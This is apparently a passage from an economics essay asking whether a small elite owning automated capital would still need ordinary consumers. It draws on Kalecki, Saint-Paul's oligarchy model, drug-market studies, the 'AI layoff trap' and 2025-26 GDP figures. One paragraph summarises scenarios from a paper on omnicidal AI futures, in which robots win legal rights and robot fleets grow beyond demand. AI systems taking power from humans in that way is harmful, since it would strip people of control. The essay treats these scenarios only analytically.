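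In a 1967 essay comparing Tugan-Baranovsky with Luxemburg, Kalecki accepted Tugan-Baranovsky's claim that an economy could keep growing by building machines to build machines, but denied that capitalism would reliably do it. Capitalists decide on investment individually rather than as a class, and each invests when his own prospects look good. Weak consumer demand makes those prospects look bad, so total investment may be too low to use the economy's full capacity.

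That objection is serious when thousands of rival firms decide separately, but less so when a few dozen owners can agree on what to build, or control enough of the supply chain to be their own main customers. Carvalho's club of owners could in principle do what Kalecki thought capitalists would not. But its members would have to trust one another not to hold back and leave the spending to others, and there is no reason in the argument to expect such trust.

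### AI systems as customers

Another answer is that machines could be the customers. In Rushkoff's scenario, trillions of AI agents would do the buying in place of about nine billion people.

Most of these purchases would add nothing to final demand. Suppose an agent sells the design of a motor for 10 dollars, having paid 8 dollars for the electricity and computing it used. The manufacturer includes the 10 dollars in the price of the robot that contains the motor. The national accounts count the robot once, when somebody buys it to keep, and treat the electricity and the design as intermediate goods. If nobody wanted the robot, the agents' trade in its inputs would stop. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* points out that today's accounts classify AI's purchases as either intermediate goods or business investment. Only the investment, such as new data centres, could replace household spending, and whether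 it would depends on the owners' reasons for investing.

AI systems could be customers in the ordinary sense if they owned what they earned and had wants of their own. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells several stories of how AI might lead to the death of nearly everyone. In one of them, robots win legal rights, join the workforce as legal persons, and become the main producers and consumers of goods. A tiny fraction of people still matter economically, as owners of robots in places that allow it. But most of the income would then belong to the robots, which contradicts the assumption that a small group of people controls them.

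Another of their stories is closer to the AK economy. Robotics companies send out fleets that mine and manufacture to make more robots, and the fleets grow well beyond what the outside economy demands. The companies want them as protection against governments and foreign rivals. Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as possibilities, not forecasts, but this one shows that people can have a reason to build machines even if they never expect to sell what the machines produce.

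### What the growth would be for

Owners with modest tastes might have no use for 14% growth. Suppose they could want at most 60 units a year. A capital stock of 300 would produce 90, enough to replace the 30 units that wear out and leave 60 to consume. At 14% a year, the stock would pass 300 within nine years. The owners would then have everything they wanted and could stop expanding for good, which economists would call stagnation.

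The objection that an economy cannot grow without ordinary consumers thus assumes that its owners need it to grow. A listed company needs to grow because its share price depends on growth, but owners who use their machines to supply themselves care about growth only as far as it brings them something they want.

Stopping the growth of capital could be disruptive. When capital reached 300, the owners would be investing 72 and consuming 18. To hold it there, they would have to cut investment to 30 and raise consumption to 60, and machine makers would lose more than half their sales. In today's economy, that would mean a depression unless those firms quickly found other things to make. Under full automation, the owners could switch the robots to making consumer goods or leave them idle, and no workers would lose their wages.

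Some owners would have reasons to keep growing. One who stopped at 300 while a rival kept growing at 14% a year would be about half the rival's size five years later, which might be dangerous if machines also do the fighting. Others may have projects that can absorb any amount of output, such as settling other planets.

If owners stop at 300, they have no reason to keep acquiring land, and the resource premise behind step (5) becomes less plausible. An economy that keeps growing by 14% a year, however, multiplies about 700-fold in fifty years, and it would run into limits on land and energy along the way. Endless investment therefore means the owners don't depend on ordinary customers, but it also gives them a reason to want the land and energy those people live on.

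### US growth in 2025 and 2026

Building data centres is already an important part of US growth, but economists disagree about how important. Ovide (2026), in *Economists debate AI’s impact on US GDP growth*, reported that some credited AI spending with half or more of growth in 2025, while others thought its effect was minimal. Knightley cites the Harvard economist Jason Furman's suggestion that investment in technology and software contributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025.

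Imports account for much of the disagreement. If a US company pays 40,000 dollars for a server made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by 40,000 dollars, and GDP does not change. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff, try to allow for this. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, and then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The categories in the Federal Reserve's accompanying table give these totals, in percentage points of annualised GDP growth:

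| Quarter | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2025, second | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 2025, third | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 2025, fourth | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| 2026, first | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), so AI-related spending supplied about a third of growth after subtracting imports. Knightley finds a similar share, 36%, for the year to the second quarter, using a narrow definition of technology investment and subtracting net imports. Without that subtraction, the narrow definition gives 44% of growth and his broadest gives 50%. All these estimates include some software and office computers unrelated to AI, because the national accounts don't list AI spending separately.

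*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) compares the AI boom with the internet technology boom of the late 1990s. CFO Dive reports that the St. Louis Fed estimated AI's contribution to GDP growth at 0.97 percentage points for the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 0.81 for technology investment in 2000. For the same three quarters, the Federal Reserve table averages 0.81 before subtracting imports and 0.64 after. By the 0.64 figure, the AI boom had not yet matched the earlier one.

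A sector can account for a large share of growth while being a small share of the economy. Suppose AI investment rises from 1 to 2 in a year while consumption rises from 68 to 69. Each contributes the same amount to growth, but consumption is more than thirty times as large. Consumer spending makes up more than two-thirds of the US economy, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026).

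The companies building data centres also expect to sell what those centres produce, mostly to businesses that employ people and sell to households, so their spending will pay off only if those customers buy. Soto and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits a buildout phase better than the start of widespread displacement of workers.

*Beyond AI Taking Jobs* lists possible signs that an economy is leaving consumers behind, including high unemployment despite strong growth and household consumption falling as a share of GDP. Neither was visible in the third quarter of 2026. Reuters reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, consumer spending grew at 4.2%, and layoffs were historically low.

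Consumption may be coming to depend on fewer people, though. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of earners accounted for about half of US consumer spending. The government's survey of household spending puts their share closer to a quarter, but such surveys tend to miss very rich households. Reuters says that higher-income households, made wealthier by the stock market, drove most of the spending in the third quarter of 2026. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* adds that total wages, adjusted for inflation, had risen only 0.6% over the year, too little to support such growth in consumption.

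AI's part in this is hard to measure. Knightley estimates that gains in wealth since the release of ChatGPT add about 144 billion dollars a year to consumer spending, or roughly 0.65% of the total. That share is small even though he attributes the whole rise in household financial wealth to AI.

Even if the top tenth of households do make half of all purchases, they could not carry on without the other nine-tenths. They number about 13 million, and many are doctors, lawyers and managers who live on their salaries. These people mostly don't belong to the elite that controls AI. Much of the top tenth's other income comes from businesses and shares whose value depends on sales to the other nine-tenths. If those customers stopped buying, many of the top tenth would lose their incomes too.

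## Which owners depend on a mass market

If most people stopped earning, a copper mine could still sell to firms that build machines for other owners, but a supermarket chain would lose nearly all its customers. A few thousand rich families do not need hundreds of supermarkets. The economy as a whole may be able to grow without ordinary consumers, but many of its owners depend on a *mass market*, meaning demand from many buyers of modest income, which lets a producer spread fixed costs.

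### Saint-Paul's hierarchy of needs

Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, works out which owners would lose if AI wiped out the middle class. People in his model buy goods in a fixed order, starting with one unit of good 1, which might be bread, then one unit of good 2, and so on until their money runs out. A richer person buys the same amount of bread as a poorer one but gets further down the list.

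There are two ways to make each good. The old technology is free for anyone to use and takes cₒ units of unskilled labour per item. The modern technology takes only cₙ units, but it also needs a team of skilled staff, whose pay is a fixed cost. Each good has one owner who controls its modern technology. That owner charges cₒ, the most he can ask without losing customers to old-fashioned producers, and earns

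x(cₒ − cₙ) − F

where x is the share of the population that buys the good and F is the pay of the skilled staff. The wage for a unit of unskilled labour is 1, and all amounts are per head of population. If too few people buy the good to cover F, the modern technology stays unused.

Suppose everyone earns 1 from unskilled labour, and each good sells for cₒ = 0.1 and costs cₙ = 0.05 to make, not counting skilled staff. An unskilled worker can then afford ten goods. If 40% of people also earn 0.5 from their skills, they can afford fifteen. The fifteen industries share the cost of the skilled staff, at about 0.013 each. Owners of the first ten goods sell to everybody and earn about 0.037 each, while owners of goods 11 to 15 sell only to skilled workers and earn about 0.007 each.

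Now AI replaces all the skilled staff, and F falls almost to zero. The first ten owners earn 0.05 each, more than before. But the skilled workers have lost their extra income, so nobody can afford more than ten goods. The owners of goods 11 to 15 therefore have no customers, even though their costs are lower than ever.

A government could bring some of these customers back by taxing profits at a rate t and paying everyone an equal basic income. Let l be what each person earns from unskilled labour. If people can afford j* goods, the tax raises t(cₒ − cₙ)j* per head. Adding this to l and dividing by the price gives

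j* = l / (cₒ(1 − t) + cₙt)

| Profit tax | Goods each person can buy | Basic income | Profit per good after tax | All profits after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| One third | 12 | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.40 |
| Two thirds | 15 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.25 |

The owner of good 12 prefers a tax of one third. At any lower rate he sells nothing, and at any higher rate he pays more tax without gaining a customer. Owners of goods up to 10 prefer no tax at all, because even the poorest people already buy what they make.

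The owners as a group always lose money on the tax. At a rate of one third, they pay 0.20, which people spend on two more goods. Half of that spending covers the cost of making the goods, so only 0.10 comes back to the owners as profit.

### What the owners would lobby for

Saint-Paul assumes that the owners have all the political power, so any redistribution has to serve some owner's interest. This exaggerates a real tendency. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, calls the American economy and society "already strongly oligarchic". Under Saint-Paul's assumption, the outcome depends on how the owners settle their differences.

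Suppose the owner of good 12 could decide alone between AI with a basic income and a ban on AI, which would preserve the skilled jobs and which Saint-Paul calls "post-Fordism". He earns 0.033 with AI and a one-third tax on profits, compared with 0.007 under the ban, so he chooses AI. But if the state can collect at most 20% of profits, people can afford only about eleven goods, and he is better off with the ban. Blocking AI is a wasteful way to keep customers, and he prefers it only when the government cannot tax and redistribute enough.

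The outcome changes if owners bid against one another for the policymaker's favour. The policy with the highest total bid wins, and this is the policy that gives the owners the largest combined profit. Moving from no tax to a tax of one third would raise the combined profit of the owners of goods 11 and 12 by about 0.07, but it would lower that of the owners of the first ten goods by about 0.17. The makers of necessities therefore outbid the others, so there is no basic income and only ten industries survive.

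The makers of necessities might still pay for a ban on AI if they expect popular pressure to push the tax above one third. Total profits are 0.40 under the ban and 0.50 with AI and no redistribution, so they would normally pay to have AI. A tax above one third would reduce total profits with AI to less than 0.40.

Owners may also value staying in business for its own sake. Suppose each gets satisfaction worth v from running a business. Fifteen owners stay in business under the ban and only ten under untaxed AI, so owners are better off in total under the ban when 0.40 + 15v is greater than 0.50 + 10v, that is, when v is above 0.02. Saint-Paul proves a similar result for a more general version of the model. An elite that cared about its companies as well as its money might therefore preserve the middle class without caring about the middle class itself.

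### How far the model reaches

Everyone in Saint-Paul's model still has unskilled work, so it does not test full automation. In the example without a tax, half of the available labour makes ten goods for everybody, and the other half makes what the owners consume, mostly with the old technology. The owners want customers' money because it buys those customers' labour. If machines did that work too, profits from selling bread would be worth much less to the owners. If people's earnings l fall to zero, j* also falls to zero at any tax rate, because a tax on profits raises nothing when nobody can buy anything.

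The model also leaves the owners' own demand out of market size, because they are so few that their purchases of any one good are negligible. Saint-Paul assumes that a tiny fixed cost remains after AI replaces the staff, which any ordinary market could cover but a handful of owners could not. If that cost were zero, the owner of good 12 could go on making it for the other owners alone. The assumption suits a car plant better than it suits versatile robots that can make one chair as easily as a thousand.

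Each owner in the model is also tied to a single good. Carvalho's rich family avoided this limit by converting its car factory to make household robots. An owner therefore depends less on a mass market if the property has other uses. Land, power stations and general-purpose data centres can serve whoever has money, but a social network funded by advertising cannot, because almost all its value comes from its users and what they buy.

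The economist Branko Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, expects AI to ruin some capitalists also by making their existing capital useless. Many of today's rich could lose their place in the elite, through obsolete equipment or lost customers, before that elite could do without everyone else. So "the owners" in the argument may be a smaller and rather different group from today's billionaires, and the billionaires who would be left out have a selfish reason to resist.

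### Millions of people sharing the cost of an invention

The richest person alive uses much the same phone as a schoolteacher. The phone is good because hundreds of millions of buyers share the cost of developing it. So even owners who don't need customers for income might need them to help fund the development of the phones and medicines the owners themselves use.

A mass market lowers the price at which an invention can cover its costs. If a drug costs a billion dollars to develop, ten million patients can pay for it at 100 dollars each, but a thousand patients would have to pay a million dollars each. A reader commenting on Milanovic's essay argues that it is more profitable to sell something to ten million people for a dollar than to ten people for a million dollars, but revenue is ten million dollars either way, and ten items cost less to make.

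The same reasoning applies to whole industries. *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) studies a country where foreign trade is costly, so its factories must sell mainly at home. They argue that such a country can industrialise only if a leading sector, such as farming or exports, brings in enough income and enough people share in it to buy a broad range of manufactured goods. An AI industry owned by a few people could bring in enough income without spreading it widely enough to support that market.

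Drugs provide some of the best evidence on how market size affects invention. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a better drug also attracts more buyers. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, addressed this problem by comparing the drugs that US regulators approved with changes in the age of the US population. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew and the market for young people's drugs shrank, for reasons unrelated to science.

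They found that when the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, about 4% more new non-generic drugs appeared. For drugs with active ingredients new to the US market, the increase was 4 to 6%. These numbers look implausibly large because potential market size reflects only the number and incomes of people in each age group, not actual sales. Sales also seem to have risen by about 4% for each 1% increase in the potential market, so new drugs rose roughly in proportion to sales.

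Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues, in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker effect. In the published version, they used worldwide deaths from the relevant diseases and countries' GDP to separate cause from effect, and estimated that a market 10% larger brings only 2.5% more new treatments. The difference matters a great deal if a market nearly disappears. Suppose spending on a disease fell by 99%. The number of new drugs would also fall by 99% if invention is proportional to sales, but by only about two-thirds on the lower estimate. Neither study observed such a collapse, so both figures are extrapolations.

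These studies also measure market size in money, not people. Acemoglu and Linn mention the argument that companies do too little research on malaria because its victims have little to spend. If a small elite received nearly all income, the market for treating its diseases could still be large, while research on everyone else's diseases almost stopped.

A more basic problem is that other people can share the owners' development costs only if they have something of their own to offer, such as labour, land or minerals. Workers offer labour today, but under full automation, people without property would have little to offer, and owners who gave them money to spend would only be getting their own money back. Suppose that a thousand owners want the billion-dollar drug. They can pay a million dollars each. If they instead give ten million people 100 dollars each to buy it, they still spend a billion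 dollars, plus the cost of making the extra pills.

### Whether cheap AI research would replace the mass market

Acemoglu and Linn's own model suggests that sufficiently good AI researchers could make up for the lost customers. The rate at which new drugs of a given type appear is

n = δπ − r

where δ is the number of innovations that a dollar of research produces, π is the yearly profit from having the best drug, and r is the interest rate. If δπ is less than r, research stops. Because δ and π multiply each other, research that is a thousand times more productive can keep up the same pace of invention with a thousandth of the profit.

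Research is only part of the fixed cost. Chips also need a plant, and even one built by robots would use a great deal of material and energy. But owners with many robots and data centres would want huge quantities of chips themselves, so chips could keep a large market without ordinary customers. Goods that only people use, such as phones and clothes, are at greater risk of losing their mass market.

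Owners may need other people for drug trials, even if they don't need them as customers. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes 1 person in 10,000, researchers must give a drug to about 30,000 people. A few thousand owners would be too few to reliably detect such a side effect by testing the drug on themselves. Accurate simulations of the human body might eventually make trials unnecessary. Until then, an elite that wanted safe drugs would have a use for a fairly large population, though being useful as test subjects would give those people little security.

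### Firms that dismiss one another's customers

Long before machines can do everything, firms may replace workers whose spending other firms rely on. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why firms might do this even when they can all see the consequences.

Suppose seven firms sell to one another's workers. A worker costs 100 and software that does the same job costs 30, so each replacement saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products. A dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by 70 and the seven firms together lose 35 in sales. Each firm bears a seventh of that loss, so the one that dismisses the worker saves 70 and loses 5 in sales, while the other six lose 30 between them.

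In this example, the extra cost of automating a job rises steadily from zero for the easiest job to 100 for the hardest. Each firm automates 65% of its jobs, stopping when the extra cost reaches 65. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full 35 in lost sales and stop at 35%. Their profits would then rise by about 6.1 per original job, compared with about 1.6 when they decide separately.

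In general, the excess share of jobs that firms automate is

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

where ℓ is the total sales lost per dismissal, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly the extra cost rises. A single firm bears the whole loss itself, so the excess is zero. With many competitors, each ignores nearly all of the damage.

In a harsher case, the software costs 70 and every job is equally easy to automate. A firm now saves 30 per job and still loses only 5 in sales, so it replaces everyone, and its rivals do the same. Each firm then saves 30 per job but loses 35 in sales, which leaves it worse off than if none had automated. Knowing this in advance doesn't help, because a firm that keeps its workers still loses the sales that its rivals' layoffs destroy.

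The same reasoning undermines the popular story of Fordism, that Henry Ford paid his workers well so that they could buy his cars. In the example, a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no firm would voluntarily share its profits for this reason. Ford's workers kept leaving, which gave him a more ordinary reason to pay well. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1988), also by Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, makes the related point that a firm paying high factory wages raises demand for other manufacturers even if it loses money itself. Reich's advice that AI companies should support redistribution in their own interest may therefore hold for all firms together but not for any one of them.

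A small group of owners could avoid this trap more easily than thousands of competitors. If one person owned all seven firms, the excess layoffs would stop. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore expect the worst problems in fragmented industries such as customer support, not among dominant technology companies. They propose a tax on each automated job equal to the harm that automating it does to other firms, which is 30 in the example. A basic income would help the people who lost their jobs, but it would not change what a firm gains by dismissing another worker.

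The trap applies to firms that sell to workers, but firms that sell machines to other owners may avoid it. In the model, firms always sell everything they make, so weaker demand lowers prices rather than idling factories. The model also covers only one sector, so it leaves out what the owners spend elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that this understates the problem, since layoffs in one sector reduce spending in all the others. But by Kalecki's equation, total profits hold up if the owners consume or invest what they save on wages.

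The owners' spending could even remove the trap within the sector. In the example with software at 30, the trap would disappear if the owners spent half their profits on the seven firms' products. With software at 70, no amount of spending out of profits would be enough, because each dismissal reduces sales by more than it cuts costs.

The amount of excess automation also depends heavily on how quickly dismissed workers find new jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a simulated labour market in which AI costs 70% of a human wage. Firms dismissed about 22 workers in a typical run. Of these, 94% found work again at some point, and about 82% had a job when the run ended. If the new jobs paid as well as the old ones, and the recovery rate in the seven-firm example were 82% instead of 30%, the excess automation would shrink from 30 percentage points to about 8.

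Real workers have usually done worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that people who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. The simulation also shows that counting dismissals misses part of the loss, since people who never get a first job can buy as little as people who have just lost one. Even when firms could not dismiss anybody, five fewer people were in work because firms used AI to fill openings that would have gone to people.

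### Layoffs in 2026

In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) cites a report by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which AI was the top reason US employers gave for job cuts in March. But employers' stated reasons are poor evidence that AI caused the cuts. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) describes "AI washing", in which executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, often pleasing investors.

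Profits are a better test. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that the distinctive sign of the trap would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, since cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. They accept that too few workers have been displaced so far to show this. In September 2026, US profit margins were at a record high and consumer spending was still growing, so there was no sign of the trap in the economy as a whole. It could still exist in particular industries without showing up in national figures.

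Even a temporary slump could matter to owners who hope one day to do without customers. Until their machines can make everything in the production loop, they must buy the missing parts from firms that employ people. If layoffs cut AI companies' sales too early, the companies might run short of money before the loop is complete. Owners with large reserves or government backing could continue anyway, but the others would still need a mass market to pay for the rest of the loop.

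## What very rich people want besides materials

Once machines could make and repair everything in the loop, the owners could stop selling things and supply themselves. Premise (2) says that machines, energy and scarce materials would then meet all their wants. Whether that is true depends on what people want when they already have enough to eat. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes a landlord who looks over his fields and imagines consuming the whole harvest himself. His desires are immense, but his stomach holds no more than a poor peasant's. He eats a little of the best, and the rest feeds the people who cook for him, fit out his palace and look after his trinkets.

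Smith concluded that the vanity of the rich feeds the poor, although the rich intend nothing of the kind. But this worked because only people could fit out a palace. Under full automation, machines could do that and make the trinkets too, so the owners' desires could be as large as the landlord's and still give nobody else a living. Other people would benefit only from desires that machines cannot satisfy. (Smith also wrote about lords who fed retainers for the sake of power, which is a separate reason for needing people.)

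We can sort the owners' wants into four kinds: physical comfort, scarce things, other people's attention and service, and standing relative to others. Premise (2) is most plausible for physical comfort. Machines that can do all work can provide food, warmth, clothing and transport. They can also provide most medicine, as long as new drugs no longer require trials on large numbers of people.

Some bodily wants may be unlimited and still require only energy and materials. Trammell's essay for Forethought mentions extra years of life, and changes to the brain that would let it experience more wellbeing in the same time. An owner could spend a fortune of any size on these, but the money would go to laboratories and computers.

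### Scarce things

Machines cannot make more of everything. Trammell and Patel suggest that future quadrillionaires might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but take no interest in the million or so family houses around Kansas City. Historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets are scarce in the same way as the beach.

Whether the elite's demand for scarce things benefits everyone else depends on who owns those things. If one member of the elite buys a Vermeer from another for a billion dollars, the money stays within the elite and neither has to hire anybody. If a fishing village owns a beach, the villagers can get rich by selling it, but only once, and the buyer doesn't need them afterwards. If he could take the beach without paying, his desire for it would make them worse off.

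Sometimes a good is scarce because people agree to count only some versions of it. A laboratory-grown diamond is the same crystal of carbon as a mined one, and a jeweller needs special instruments to tell them apart, but it sells for much less. Buyers who pay extra for a mined stone are paying for its origin, and they rely on a shared understanding, backed by certificates, that only stones from the ground count as the rare kind. Robots can make diamonds from gas and electricity, but the higher price of mined stones depends on people caring where a diamond came from, which robots cannot make them do.

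"Luxury materials" is a misleading item on the owners' list, because a luxury may depend on other people's opinions as much as on what it is made of. However, those people could be few. Twenty owners could agree that only robots from the first production run are worth having, much as stamp collectors prize misprints. Such an agreement can also break down, as when each buyer who is happy with a laboratory-grown stone makes mined ones slightly less impressive.

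### Standing relative to others

A *positional good* is one that people value because others lack it, such as a rank or an exclusive address. A beautiful beach, by contrast, would be pleasant even if everybody had one. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he contrasted the material economy, in which rising productivity can give everyone more, with a positional economy, in which one person's gain is another's loss. If everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Similarly, if ten owners each had ten times as many robots, still only one of them could rank first.

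In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described how people compete for rank through spending, which he called conspicuous consumption. One of his examples is a hand-wrought silver spoon that cost ten or twenty dollars but worked no better than an aluminium one costing ten or twenty cents. Households could also display wealth by keeping footmen standing about in livery, which showed that they could afford to waste the men's time. A robot footman would serve meals more reliably, but if robots were cheap, keeping one idle would not be a sign of wealth.

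Some experimental evidence suggests that people enjoy having what others are denied, and will pay for it even when nobody is watching. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász in which subjects were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product after learning that a random subset of people would be unable to buy it. Because the exclusion was random, subjects couldn't take it as a sign of quality, and because they were anonymous, they couldn't have been showing off. Imas's essay doesn't give the number of subjects, and what ordinary people will pay for an experimenter's product may be a poor guide to what billionaires want.

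If owners have this taste, premise (2) is false, because they need somebody to exclude. But this need would hardly help the people excluded. They meet it by going without, so an owner with this taste would have a reason to keep them poor. The person excluded could also be another owner who lost the auction.

Trammell argues that the very rich would need only each other to compete for status. They already do so by buying sports teams, racehorses, media outlets and famous restaurants, often accepting lower returns. They also compete directly over who is richest. In principle, two people could compete forever over who has more machines, with nobody else involved.

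Most of these examples depend on the public more than Trammell's conclusion suggests. A football club gets its glamour from its supporters, and a famous restaurant gets some of its glamour from the people who cannot get a table. His other examples, Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, fit better because their owners probably only need to impress a rival, though even these companies launch their rockets in front of cameras.

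Smith thought that the rich enjoy their wealth mainly because it attracts the world's attention. An owner with this motive wants an audience of people, and machines programmed to cheer would probably not satisfy him. Imas observes that today's very rich spend a lot of time on online platforms trying to get other people to hear and discuss their thoughts.

Attention is cheap, though, since millions of people follow celebrities for free. V₁ − V₀, as defined earlier, could be large for an audience because a vain owner might pay a fortune to keep it. The audience might still receive nothing, since it would watch anyway. Vanity gives an owner a reason to keep the public from dying out, but little reason to make it comfortable. The public would get a better deal if owners competed for followers and followers could switch between owners.

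### The demand for human service

A rich person may need only one other rich person to compare fortunes with, but needs workers in order to be served by people. Imas, a professor at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, expects such work to remain a substantial part of the economy. He uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services whose value depends partly on the human being who provides them. It includes the arts, nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality.

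Imas starts from the history of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of such shifts to people becoming richer and the rest to changes in relative prices. He expects AI to make manufactured goods cheap too, and people to spend more on things that feel personal or exclusive, as things do when humans are involved in them. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but doesn't think it will fall to zero.

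The essay opens with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Starbucks's chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats" with persuading customers to stay. Only the notes require a person, which weakens the example.

Spending data offer broader support. In a US government survey for 2022, the highest-income fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the lowest-income fifth. Imas reports much larger ratios for eating out, entertainment and education. Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, found that across all consumer spending, households with higher incomes spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

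In a working paper of the same title, Hubmer (2018) measured this by tracing about 400 goods and services back through their supply chains, so that the labour in a hotel stay includes the work of the people who made the towels. He then matched the results to household spending records. The pattern held throughout 1980–2015. On its own, it implies that growth should raise the labour share, because people spend more on labour-intensive things as they get richer.

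Yet the labour share of US output fell by about 5.3 percentage points between 1982 and 2007. Hubmer argues that equipment became cheaper so quickly that firms replaced labour faster than richer households' tastes increased the demand for it. He estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 1.35, which would make them substitutes already, contrary to most studies.

Hubmer's finding also concerns labour in general, not human company specifically. A hotel guest may never see the person who cleans the room, and would lose nothing if a robot cleaned it equally well. Under full automation, rich households would pay people only for work they value because a person does it. Household surveys cannot separate spending on this work from spending on other labour.

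The same problem affects Imas's estimate that relational categories employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, because a hospital's payroll includes its billing department. In a June 2026 interview that Patel held with him and Trammell, Imas suggests looking at tasks within jobs. A machine might do all of a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, while patients still pay more to have a person give them the news and comfort them. Economists would need to know how much extra customers would pay to have a person perform each service, and Imas says nobody has collected the data.

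The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people bid real money for physical art prints. The experimenters varied whether they described a print as made by a person or by AI, and as the only copy or one of 500. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. In the interview, he says instead that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints. In both accounts, exclusivity adds more value to human work.

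Imas thinks bidders see anything made by AI as reproducible, whatever the experimenter tells them about the number of copies. If so, "made by a person" is a kind of scarcity that people agree on, much like "mined", and a convincing false label would work as well as a true one. Human makers would need someone trustworthy to certify their work, and Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he thinks may emerge.

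### Whether the taste would outlast better machines

Even a weak taste for human service could make it very valuable. Trammell illustrates this with a formula for how satisfied a person is,

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods the person consumes and L the quantity of human service. However many goods there are, they provide at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human service can add at most 1 more. People could evidently live well without it. But L is limited by the number of people, and K is not. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect how much satisfaction a little more of each would add, spending changes as follows:

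| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on human service | Goods that one unit of service buys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 |

At K = 10, people have nearly all the goods they could want, so another robot-made coat is worth almost nothing to them. They still value a song as much as ever.

Trammell nevertheless doubts this will happen, partly because human service takes up the buyer's time, which is limited even for the rich. Suppose an evening at a concert is worth 5 to an owner and the best machine-made entertainment is worth 3, so she goes to the concert. If the machines improve until their entertainment is worth 8, she will stay at home even if the ticket is free. The same applies to a human driver once a driverless car is more comfortable, and to hand-made chairs that take up space better ones could use. It applies less to a waiter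 or a string quartet at a dinner she would be eating anyway.

His other main reason is that the formula treats machine-made goods as a single product that people eventually have enough of, when in practice inventors keep adding new ones. A medieval Mongolian economist could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. People today are far richer than that, but they still spend a negligible share of their money on singers, largely because they can now buy cars and telephones. Trammell also cites Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today. The drink kept its identity and its loyal customers, but new drinks took most of the growth.

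In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell applies this to the evidence from rich households. Rich people today can choose only among goods that already exist, so using billionaires' spending to predict future spending is like predicting a modern American's budget from that of a medieval lord with the same real income. The lord would have spent heavily on attendants, partly because he could not buy a washing machine.

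Preferences may also change. The bidders in the print experiment formed their tastes when machines were worse than people at most things, and some of their dislike of AI work may come from assuming it is worse. Someone who has had an excellent AI tutor since the age of five may not miss having a human one. Imas replies that evolution favors a desire for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children than people who are content with a simulation. That may be right over many generations, but it is weak evidence of what owners will want in thirty years.

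Chess is a better reason to think the taste could last. Computers have played better than the best humans since the 1990s, and people still spend more on watching human players than on watching machines. But a few hundred professionals can satisfy that demand. Much of the growth in human services so far has been in work that machines could not do, such as nursing, teaching and hairdressing, so we can't infer from it whether buyers would still want people in those jobs if machines did them well.

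### What the owners' tastes could pay for

Suppose output grows tenfold, which would take about 18 years at the AK economy's rate of 14% a year. Suppose also that the owners consume 20% of output, as in that example, and spend a tenth of their consumption on services provided by people. If today's output is 100, future output is 1,000, of which the owners consume 200 and spend 20 on these services. With a labour share of 60%, today's wages total 60, so this spending equals about a third of them.

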